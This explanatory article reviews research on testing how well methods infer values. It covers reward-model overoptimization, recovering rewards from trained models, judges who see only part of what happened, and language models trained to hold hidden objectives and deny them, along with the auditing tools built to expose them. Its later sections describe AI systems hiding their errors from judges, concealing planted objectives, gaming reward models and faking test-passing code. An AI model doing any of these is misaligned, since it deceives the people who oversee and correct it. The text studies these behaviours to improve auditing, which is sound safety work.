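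When the method mistook a learner for a fixed agent, or the reverse, it gave the true reward a probability of just over 4 per cent after 181 journeys. The first journeys did the most harm, because a learner who hasn't yet found the rewards looks like someone who doesn't want them. A method that allowed for learning but had the details wrong still did well in most cases. This is encouraging because a rough idea of how people learn is much easier to get than an exact one.

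Tests like these also show that an agent's flaw can help an observer who knows about it to infer the agent's rewards. In some of Giles and Chan's worlds, learners revealed more about their rewards than fixed agents did, because their changes in behavior after each result showed which rewards they were seeking. *Human irrationality* gives a similar example, in which a dangerous hole lies between the agent and two rewards. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it prefers, while a rational agent stays away whichever reward is larger, so its behavior doesn't reveal its preference.

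The tester still has to think of a flaw before planting it. Shah and colleagues warn that people may have systematic biases unlike the five they tried, and the list of biases keeps growing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several methods built to learn people's flaws, including Evans and colleagues', assume that behaviour doesn't change. A method that has passed with twenty kinds of planted agent deserves more trust than one that has passed only with the kind it was designed for, but how much more depends on whether people resemble any of the twenty.

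### Behaviour paired with known rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues' method, Supervised Reward Inference, estimates rewards without modelling the agent. It trains a network on pairs of recorded behaviour and the reward of the task that behaviour came from. Once trained, the network uses new behaviour to estimate the reward of any state directly. Shah and colleagues' first method also needed known rewards, but used them to learn a planner and then inferred new rewards by working backwards from that planner.

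The experiments use a simulated robot arm and demonstrators that behave oddly. One only gestures towards the place where it wants an object put. The robot learned to move the object from these gestures and scored 0.822, on a scale where 0 means no closer to the goal than at the start and 1 means at the goal. Three standard imitation methods scored about zero, and a robot trained on the true reward scored 0.903. The method also worked when other demonstrators reached for the wrong place, in some cases the mirror image of the right one. In a simple reaching task, it needed little data, scoring 0.79 after 80 training tasks with 1,000 labelled states each.

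Schwarzer and colleagues prove that as the number of training pairs grows, the inferred reward approaches the best estimate that the behaviour allows. One condition is that the training pairs come from the same distribution as the behaviour the network will later interpret. This makes the test circular again, this time because of the training data. A network trained on demonstrators who reach for the mirror image of their goal would misread an ordinary person reaching for a cup and send the robot to the opposite side of the table. If half the tea drinkers in the training data secretly hated tea, the best estimate for the next tea drinker would be that tea is worth nothing to him.

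For people, then, the results depend on where the pairs come from. Schwarzer and colleagues first suggest giving participants a known reward and recording how they pursue it. An experimenter could pay people a penny for every point in a driving game. This would show how they plan and what mistakes they make, and earlier researchers have used such tasks to estimate how random people's behaviour is or what false beliefs they hold. But the experimenter has to assume that the participants want only the pennies, and that they plan the same way when pursuing their own goals. Shah and colleagues doubt the second assumption because people may have different biases for different tasks. For example, the way a smoker plays the game may not show how he plans around a craving.

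Schwarzer and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume known rewards when people's goals are implicit or involve trade-offs, which is true of most of what anyone would want to learn about human values. For those cases, they propose recording people in ordinary life and having others label their goals or preferences, or estimating rewards from speech and facial expressions. The labels would themselves be inferences about values, made by other people or by another program. If an observer writes that a woman on a train platform wanted to get to work early, when she was actually avoiding someone on the next train, the network will be trained on the wrong goal as if it were correct.

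## Reward models standing in for human judges

Developers of language models usually ask people to pick the better of two answers, which is easier than stating their goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training chatbots to give answers that people like, starts with these picks. The task is to infer the judge's values from a long list of them.

Suppose a judge reads two answers to a question about a dripping tap. Answer A names the washer to replace, and answer B gives general advice about plumbing. Under the usual assumption, the probability that she picks A depends only on the difference between the rewards she attaches to the two answers:

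$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper. As with the commuter, if the judge picks A 73 times in 100, she values it about one point more than B. Adding ten points to the value of both answers would not change her picks.

Human judges will never read most of the answers a language model could write, so researchers train a reward model on the choices the judges have made. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer returns a single number instead of the next word. Training adjusts it so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It can then score answers that nobody has read, and developers use those scores to improve the chatbot.

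### A gold model in place of the judge

As with the helicopter pilot, nobody has a correct list of the judge's values to compare with the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judge with a second reward model, which they called the gold model, and defined its scores as the true values. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

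The gold model compared pairs of answers written by a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, and the answer with the higher gold score always won. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth of them for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the language model's answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed. The gold score corresponds to the planted reward in the planted-value test, and the proxy corresponds to the estimate.

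The researchers optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model to write answers that scored well.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far either method moves from the original language model. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so ten samples give a divergence of 1.4 and a thousand give 5.9.

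### How the gold score rises and then falls

The proxy score kept rising as optimization continued, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann rule.) In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial slope, and β determines how soon the gains turn into losses.

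The fitted coefficients appear only in plots, so the following example uses made-up ones, α = 1 and β = 0.25. A gold score of 0 is the original model's average, and one point is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

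The peak is at d = α/2β, which is 2 here, or about 147 samples. After that, each sample makes the chosen answer worse on average, although its proxy score goes up. If the curve held that far, picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of 24 million would be no better than taking the first.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with 60,000. That is much better evidence than a good fit to data they already had. They acknowledge that their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

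Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach its peak gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their gold scores look more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaks somewhat higher. Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and training four times on the same small set did not improve them.

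These curves vary how hard the proxy is optimized, whereas the earlier tests in grid worlds always used the best policy for the inferred reward. Policy loss depends on the strength of optimization as well as on the estimate, since a proxy that gives good results with 147 samples may give bad ones with millions.

Random error in the proxy alone would not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 3 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold score 1.5 points above average, and for one that scores 4 points above, the figure is 2. The expected gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it keeps rising.

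Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline happens mostly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

One such search used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among a hundred, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55.

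The gold model also rates the pothole above the sponge, so the experiment counts the pothole as the better answer, though most people would disagree. The test can't detect a mistake in the gold model because it measures how well the proxy learned that model's values.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule relating their results to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models and proposed such a rule in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000.

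Their theory treats answers as random draws from a bell curve of quality. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it, so a hundred times as many candidates adds only 1.4. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and no method can do better than pick the best of the answers it has information about. The gain over the original model is therefore at most

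$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. The K in the formula matches the initial rise that Gao and colleagues observed, which was roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. The formula also suggests how far to optimize. A hundred times as many comparisons justify an increase in K of ln 100, or 4.6, which in best-of-n sampling means about a hundred times as many samples.

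The peak gold score grew very slowly with the amount of data. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, one based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. The log M curve fitted slightly better than the square-root curve when the labels were noisy, while the square-root curve fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. Diminishing returns are therefore well supported, but the exact formula is less certain.

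The theory also explains the ceiling on the gold score better than it explains the decline. Its proof uses an ideal proxy, whose score for each answer is the best estimate of the gold score that the comparisons allow. With this proxy, the expected gold score equals the expected proxy score, so optimizing further against the proxy can't lower the expected gold score. The decline must come from the ways real proxies fall short of this ideal.

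Aouad and colleagues report that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models or scoring uncertain answers cautiously can reduce the damage. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

Gao and colleagues infer a reward from comparisons and then train on it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a language model already trained with RLHF and try to recover the reward it was trained on. They need samples from that model and from the baseline model it was trained from, but no access to the reward or the training records.

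Their method assumes that training changed the probability of each answer y to a prompt x by the Boltzmann rule:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(R(x, y))$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose training raises one answer's probability from 2 to 6 per cent and lowers another's from 2 to 1 per cent. The first has tripled and the second has halved, so their rewards differ by ln 6, or about 1.8 points. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels when their rewards are compared.

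Real answers are too long and varied for anyone to count how often each occurs. Beigi and colleagues instead train a network on sets of five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the baseline. The network learns to score the trained model's answer highest. They prove that this determines the reward up to a constant that can differ between prompts. The scores can therefore show which of two answers to the same prompt earns more reward, but they can't be used to compare answers to different prompts.

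Researchers tested the method by training a 7-billion-parameter model on each of five existing reward models and comparing the recovered rewards with the originals.

| Reward model used in training | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Overlap in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
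| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The agreement is good, though the recovered reward still gets about one pair in seven wrong. Beigi and colleagues claim in their introduction that the correlation was at least 0.89 in every case, but their results reach that figure for only one of the five. The overlap in the top tenth matters because a model that exploits flaws in a reward does so with high-scoring answers. More data probably wouldn't help much, since the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 training examples to 0.89 with 50,000 and stayed there with 100,000.

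They also used the recovered rewards to train new models from the baseline. On average, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer over the original model's 48 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no overall preference. In a comparison of methods, the baseline scored 2.15 on the true reward, the model trained on the recovered reward scored 4.41 and the original scored 4.55.

But a rival method scored 4.52 by training the baseline to prefer the original model's answers, without producing a separate reward model. As with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, good results don't require the true reward. The correlations are therefore better evidence than the scores that Beigi and colleagues' method recovers values, and they could calculate those correlations only because they knew the five rewards.

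The conditions suited the method, because RLHF with a penalty on KL divergence is meant to produce the kind of change the formula describes. This is a mild case of the circularity in Tian and colleagues' simulated tests. The method also reveals only what training changed. If the baseline always answers in English, the samples can't show whether the reward favoured English. Nor does the method show whether a model adopts the reward it was trained on as a goal of its own.

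### What a gold model leaves out

Unlike human judges, a gold model gives an answer the same score every time, has the whole answer as input, and has fixed standards. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

Inconsistency is the easiest of these to add back. In some of their experiments, Aouad and colleagues drew the gold model's picks at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed about a third of the 300,000 labels. The peak gold score still grew slowly with the data, much as before. But these errors are independent and tend to cancel out. If a judge always overrates long answers, her errors don't cancel out, and training the proxy on more of her picks only teaches it her bias more precisely.

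A judge's limited view can do more harm. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically, starting from a known result for a judge who sees everything and compares whole sequences of events by the Boltzmann rule. With unlimited comparisons, her choices determine the return (total discounted reward) of every sequence, up to one constant shared by all. This follows because each probability of picking one sequence over another corresponds to exactly one difference in return. Adding a constant to every return leaves the best policy unchanged, so this judge's comparisons are enough to identify it.

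Suppose the judge sees only part of what happened. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and the judge reads the log. The agent can install a package normally, install it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. If the log shows nothing about the package, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the failure.

In an invented example of this effect, the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and skipping the package 0. When the log shows neither success nor failure, the judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so she values that log at −0.6.

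| What the agent does | True average return | Average return as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.6 |

A standard reward learner mistakes the last column for the judge's values and trains the agent to hide its errors. An installation that doesn't hide errors would look best to the judge only if she suspected that more than two-thirds of silent logs concealed a failure.

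Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally logs nothing. If the judge suspects that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print a long report that she would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better to the judge and makes her overestimate its results more. In the second, overjustification, a policy makes her underestimate its results less but achieves a lower true return. They prove that at least one of these faults must occur, compared with a truly optimal policy, whenever some policies that look best are not optimal and some optimal policies do not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

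They then ask whether a learner could correct for the judge's limited view if it knew exactly what she believes after seeing each log. Sometimes it can, as in the example with the long report, where her picks still determine the return up to a constant. It cannot in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed the error messages. From her picks, the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases.

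If the judge thinks an open success and a success with errors suppressed are equally likely, she makes exactly the same choices whether she values them at 6 and 6 or at 2 and 10. With the second pair of values, hiding errors seems to be worth 2 on average and an open installation −1. A learner that knows her beliefs perfectly and has unlimited data can therefore still train the agent to hide its errors.

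Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the judge's picks cannot rule out a change to the return if some reward function could produce it and it averages to zero under her beliefs after each possible observation. If no such change exists, a small mistake about her beliefs leads to only a small mistake about her values.

The researchers tested this with a synthetic judge whose values and beliefs they had chosen, so the experiment was itself a small planted-value test. In four settings, the standard learner never found the best policy. The learner that knew the judge's beliefs found it in three, though in one of those the theory didn't determine the answer and the researchers attributed the success to luck. A learner working with human judges would first have to infer their beliefs, which differ from person to person, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

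Researchers could apply the same test to language models by restricting what a gold model sees. The restricted model would choose between answers based on only part of each one, and the researchers would score the results with a gold model given the full answers. The designer would know which score to treat as the truth, because a full view is better than a partial one by any reasonable standard.

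Testing value inference with a gold reward model is harder when the judge it stands in for changes her mind, and Lang and colleagues assume that their judge never does. Suppose she decides after 500 comparisons that she has been giving too much credit to confident-sounding answers, and marks them down from then on. A designer can easily build a gold model that switches standards at the same point, and will know both sets of values exactly. But to score what a method has inferred, the designer must decide whether the later standard corrects the earlier one or merely replaces it.

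## Language models trained to hold a hidden objective

Designers know the values of a gold model or the tea hater because they define those values themselves. A language model has billions of unlabelled parameters, and nobody knows how to write an objective into them directly. Designers can only choose what to train the model on, then try to find out what the model has learned.

A model's training data can be a poor description of the values it ends up with. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) study several models that other researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of data. One was fine-tuned only on lists of numbers and ended up with a love of cats. Minder and colleagues chose it because no other openly available model of the kind reliably showed its intended preference. Other models were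 fine-tuned on bad medical advice and then behaved badly on unrelated subjects as well.

A designer can avoid this uncertainty by putting the objective in the model's instructions. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) told a model to book flights for a group of visitors and secretly use only American Airlines, even though it cost far more, so they knew the hidden objective word for word. But a model can follow a secret instruction without valuing the objective itself, and the models completed their hidden tasks in 45 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the task. Li and colleagues score an interrogation by whether it reveals what the model was told to do, regardless of whether the model did it. Training comes closer to giving a model values of its own, but the designer then needs evidence of what those values are.

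### How Marks and colleagues planted an objective

The best-known attempt is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They wanted a model that writes whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when this does nothing for the user. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. ("Model organism" is a term borrowed from biology for a model that researchers give a known fault in order to study it.)

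In the first of three training stages, the model learns about 52 fictional biases of reward models from synthetic documents. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with unnecessary decimal places and answers that end by recommending a film.

The second stage trains the model to act on most of them. Marks and colleagues had it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning. For the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues instead used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In one conversation they published, the model explains photosynthesis, gives the plant's efficiency both as a percentage and as odds, and ends by recommending two documentaries.

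The third stage trains the model not to admit any of this when asked. This fits the planted objective, because one of the 52 supposed biases is strongly against answers that acknowledge flaws in the training process.

### Evidence that the plant took hold

A model that adds chocolate to every recipe may be trying to please a reward model, or it may just have picked up the habit. To tell these apart, the researchers left five biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for acting on them. It would have reason to act on these five if it aimed to please reward models in general, but not if it had only learned separate habits.

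Marks and colleagues report that their model acted on biases it had not practised. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five of which the model had practised. They found that DPO made the model exploit both the practised and the unpractised biases more often.

Planting an objective can also fail. A model trained only by supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers didn't extend its behaviour to the five unpractised biases. The documents and the designers' intention were the same as before, but this model had apparently learned something narrower. If a tester used it without checking it, an auditor who correctly reported a set of habits would lose marks for missing an objective the model didn't have. This error can't happen in a grid world, where the program defines the planted reward.

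The other evidence is weaker. Before the third stage, the model would explain its film recommendations by saying that reward models favoured them. This shows that it could connect its recommendations to reward models' preferences, but it might have been repeating the documents it had read rather than giving its actual reason. The replicators also examined the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these into thousands of features. Only a few are active at once, and many respond to a recognizable topic. One feature was active both when the model exploited several quite different biases and when it read the documents about them. A single objective might well produce such a feature, but in the original Llama the same feature responds to chemistry and technology, so its meaning is uncertain.

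None of these tests can distinguish a model that wants high scores from one that is playing an assistant with that flaw, because both will add the chocolate. This is the same problem as with the three tea drinkers. The designer of a language model has to face it before the test begins, when deciding what the right answer is.

A designer can at least check that a behaviour has the intended trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted three biases in models that answer medical questions, including diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman and choosing a low dose when the patient is Asian. They tested each model on cases with the trigger and on matching cases without it. A model that diagnoses arthritis in everyone would pass the first test and fail the second. They audited only the 163 models that passed both.

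### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues then ran a game in which four teams investigated their model for worrying behaviour and its causes. The teams knew nothing about the model's objective or training. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Some of the prompts took the model out of its usual role, for example by having it write the user's next message or continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the first approach revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples from Marks and colleagues' model, and the second in 11.4 per cent. Both rates were close to zero in the replicated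 model. Objectives planted in nearly the same way can therefore differ considerably in how easily an auditor finds them.

The training data contained documents that describe the biases in plain English, which makes searching it less impressive. A company that audits its own model also has the training data, but nobody will have written documents about an objective the model picked up by accident.

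Another drawback of the game is that no team can play it twice. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes replacing the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42 per cent. Sparse autoencoders and data searches were again the key tools. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may do less well on other models, because they were developed on the same game.

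A later method did far better on the narrower question of whether a given answer exploits a planted bias. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained a small add-on for the replicated model that stays off while the model answers, then turns on to review the answer. None of its training examples contained the planted biases. The add-on flagged 96.6 per cent of answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3 per cent of those that did not. Given the same answers, an ordinary Llama flagged 46.1 per cent of the biased ones, and the model without the add-on flagged none.

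Dietz and colleagues take this as evidence that the reviewer has access to knowledge inside the model, and the reviews often name the fictional bias correctly. But the reviewer runs on a model that was trained on the documents, so it may simply recognize the biases, as any informed reader would. A Llama trained on the documents but not trained to exploit the biases would be a fairer comparison. Recognizing a biased answer is also easier than inferring the model's objective.

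### Fifty-six planted models

The results so far come from a single objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, each in four ways, producing 56 models. One behaviour is a concern for animal welfare so strong that the model withholds information from users who might harm animals. Others are a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, scepticism about AI regulation, and a tone that gets peppier as a conversation goes on.

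The four ways combine two methods of planting a behaviour with two methods of training the model not to admit it. To plant a behaviour by demonstration, the researchers trained the model on 3,000 conversations that displayed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they used 40,000 synthetic documents about tests in which a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and then told the model that it was PRISM-4. They tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, and every model showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

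This check covers only behaviour. An auditor who reports a preference for Russia gets full credit whether the model is loyal to Russia or has only learned to phrase things in a certain way. The training also taught Llama to play a role, so it is debatable whether the preference belongs to Llama or to the role. AuditBench therefore tests whether an auditor can find hidden behaviour. This is a step towards value inference, but the difficult part is working out whether the behaviour comes from a value, and AuditBench doesn't test that.

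The auditor was an AI agent that questioned the model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right. This test is lenient for a behaviour like flattery, which an auditor might guess about any chatbot. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives some of the results.

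| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus texts for the model to continue | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second AI model writing the texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the model, with a second AI model setting up the prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

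The text-continuation tool helped only when a second AI model wrote a wide variety of texts. Without that second model, the agents ignored the tool in two-thirds of their runs. Steering towards honesty, which adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the model's activations, made the models confess to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these.

Agents sometimes had the evidence but misread it. Some models fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder correctly pointed to features about the format of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for faked solutions. Summaries of conversations with the peppy model described its rising enthusiasm directly, but agents attributed it to flattery. In other cases, agents succeeded much more often with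 a particular tool. With ordinary chat, they detected one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. They detected it in 8 with the sparse autoencoder and in 15 with a second model writing the texts.

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents, and in 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned it from demonstrations. On the hardest group, agents did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with ordinary chat, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who tested only on the easiest group would therefore have recommended tools that give little or no help on the hardest.

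### Three planted objectives inside two models

*AuditBench* scores a whole investigation. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) instead tests whether a tool for reading activations gives the planted objective a prominent place among the thousands of features it finds. The three objectives, each tested in both Mistral and Qwen, were to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's theory of the planets, and to advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

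Their method starts with four other language models and builds one shared set of features, which they call an atlas, from the activations of all four. When a new model arrives, they predict its activations from the atlas as well as a linear formula can and keep what is left over:

$$r_\star = h_\star - D_\star z_A$$

Here h⋆ is the new model's activations, z_A is the atlas features active on the same text, and D⋆ is the fitted formula. A second sparse autoencoder then extracts features from the remainder r⋆. This remainder should no longer contain anything the new model shares with the other four, so an unusual objective should stand out.

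The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three on each model. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked twelfth with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth with a method that compares the model with one other model. Wu and Che did not run these two methods on Qwen. When they suppressed the leading features as the model wrote, the share of answers that pursued the objective fell from 100 per cent to zero. This is also good evidence about the planted objective, because it shows that these features helped cause the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

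The ranking is less of a discovery than it appears, though, because Wu and Che had to know the objective to produce it. They sorted answers by whether they pursued the objective, then ranked features by how much more active they were in the answers that did. An auditor given the same two sets would see Lunaria Mousse throughout one of them and would hardly need to look inside the model. The method could be more useful for an objective that changes answers in ways a reader can't easily see, but these three don't test that.

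### Are planted objectives unusually easy to find?

Minder and colleagues argue that models like these give auditors an unfair advantage. They gave 10,000 passages of ordinary web text both to a fine-tuned model and to the model it came from, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five word positions:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

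N is the number of passages, x_i is one passage and j is the position. The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but when Minder and colleagues translated the average into words, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top words were relevant to what the model had learned. When they added the average back into the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting a cake recipe.

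They tried this on 33 models. An AI agent that saw the results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't see the results identified it for 39 per cent. For the finer details of what a model had learned, the figures were 30 per cent with the results and 1 per cent without them.

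The likely cause is that every training example concerned the same subject. If every document is about cake, a model can predict them slightly better by shifting its activations toward cake on every input. To check this, Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the activations. The models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Training a model to chat, which uses a wide range of examples, left few traces or none. An auditor who looks for planted objectives by reading these traces may therefore miss one that came from broad training.

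The best tools in *AuditBench* didn't use activations, but this only partly answers the objection, because a model's output can also reveal traces of its training data. The most successful tool, which has the model continue a text, found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs on one group of models trained on documents, but had only a modest advantage on models trained on conversations. Continuing a text is exactly what the documents had trained the first group to do. Similarly, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Agents discovered this by having the models write user messages, in which the users claimed to work at Anthropic.

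*AuditBench* also offers a better reply, which is to test on models made in several ways and not to trust a tool that works on only one kind. Its hardest models were hard to expose because of how they had learned the behaviour and learned not to admit it. That doesn't make them similar to models whose objectives came from broad training, and Sheshadri and colleagues list narrow fine-tuning among the limitations of their benchmark.

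A designer can also try to remove the traces. Minder and colleagues found that adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents greatly reduced them, and that with equal amounts of each, their agents no longer did well. But the models also absorbed the false facts less thoroughly, and in the smallest Llama they tried, the traces and the false beliefs faded together. Adding too much ordinary text would therefore produce a realistic model with no planted value left to find.

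Wang and colleagues tried the same remedy, mixing in ordinary conversations, and advise against it. Their medical models had almost no readable traces to begin with, and the added conversations changed how the models reasoned in writing. After one such mixture, 11.1 per cent of the written reasoning was in bullet points, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original model. The two findings are compatible because Minder and colleagues' false-fact models learned from thousands of documents on one subject, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs only to pick an answer and included cases in which the bias should not apply. Traces seem to depend on how the designer plants the objective, so a tester should measure them in each model.

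For making such models, Wang and colleagues prefer DPO to supervised fine-tuning because it preserves more of the original model's medical knowledge. They then average the trained model's parameters with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

At q = 0.8, one model with a planted age bias showed the bias as often as it had before averaging, while its general abilities moved closer to those of the original model. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to count as planted.

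Careless planting can also make an objective harder to find. Some models in an older collection were trained to answer only yes or no, so they give no reason when an auditor asks them to explain a decision, and the auditor loses a useful source of evidence. Across 19 models in another collection, a tool that translates activations into words recovered the planted quirk more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

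In the medical models, however, the direction of the effect varied. Race bias was easier to see in models that had kept more medical accuracy, and gender bias was harder to see in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. So the objection is right that narrow training distorts the test, but simply lowering the scores would not correct the distortion.

### Objectives that nobody planted

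Auditors already use these methods on models with no planted objective. Anthropic's agents helped examine Claude Opus 4 before its release and found several unexpected behaviours, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the automated tester whose summaries appear in the *AuditBench* table, elicited deception and other misbehaviour in 14 leading models.

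Other researchers can confirm a finding like this without a planted answer, by running the same conversations and seeing whether the behaviour recurs. But they can't learn from the real model how much the audit missed. Planting behaviours in a model lets them estimate this, because they know what was there to find. In one test, Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours.

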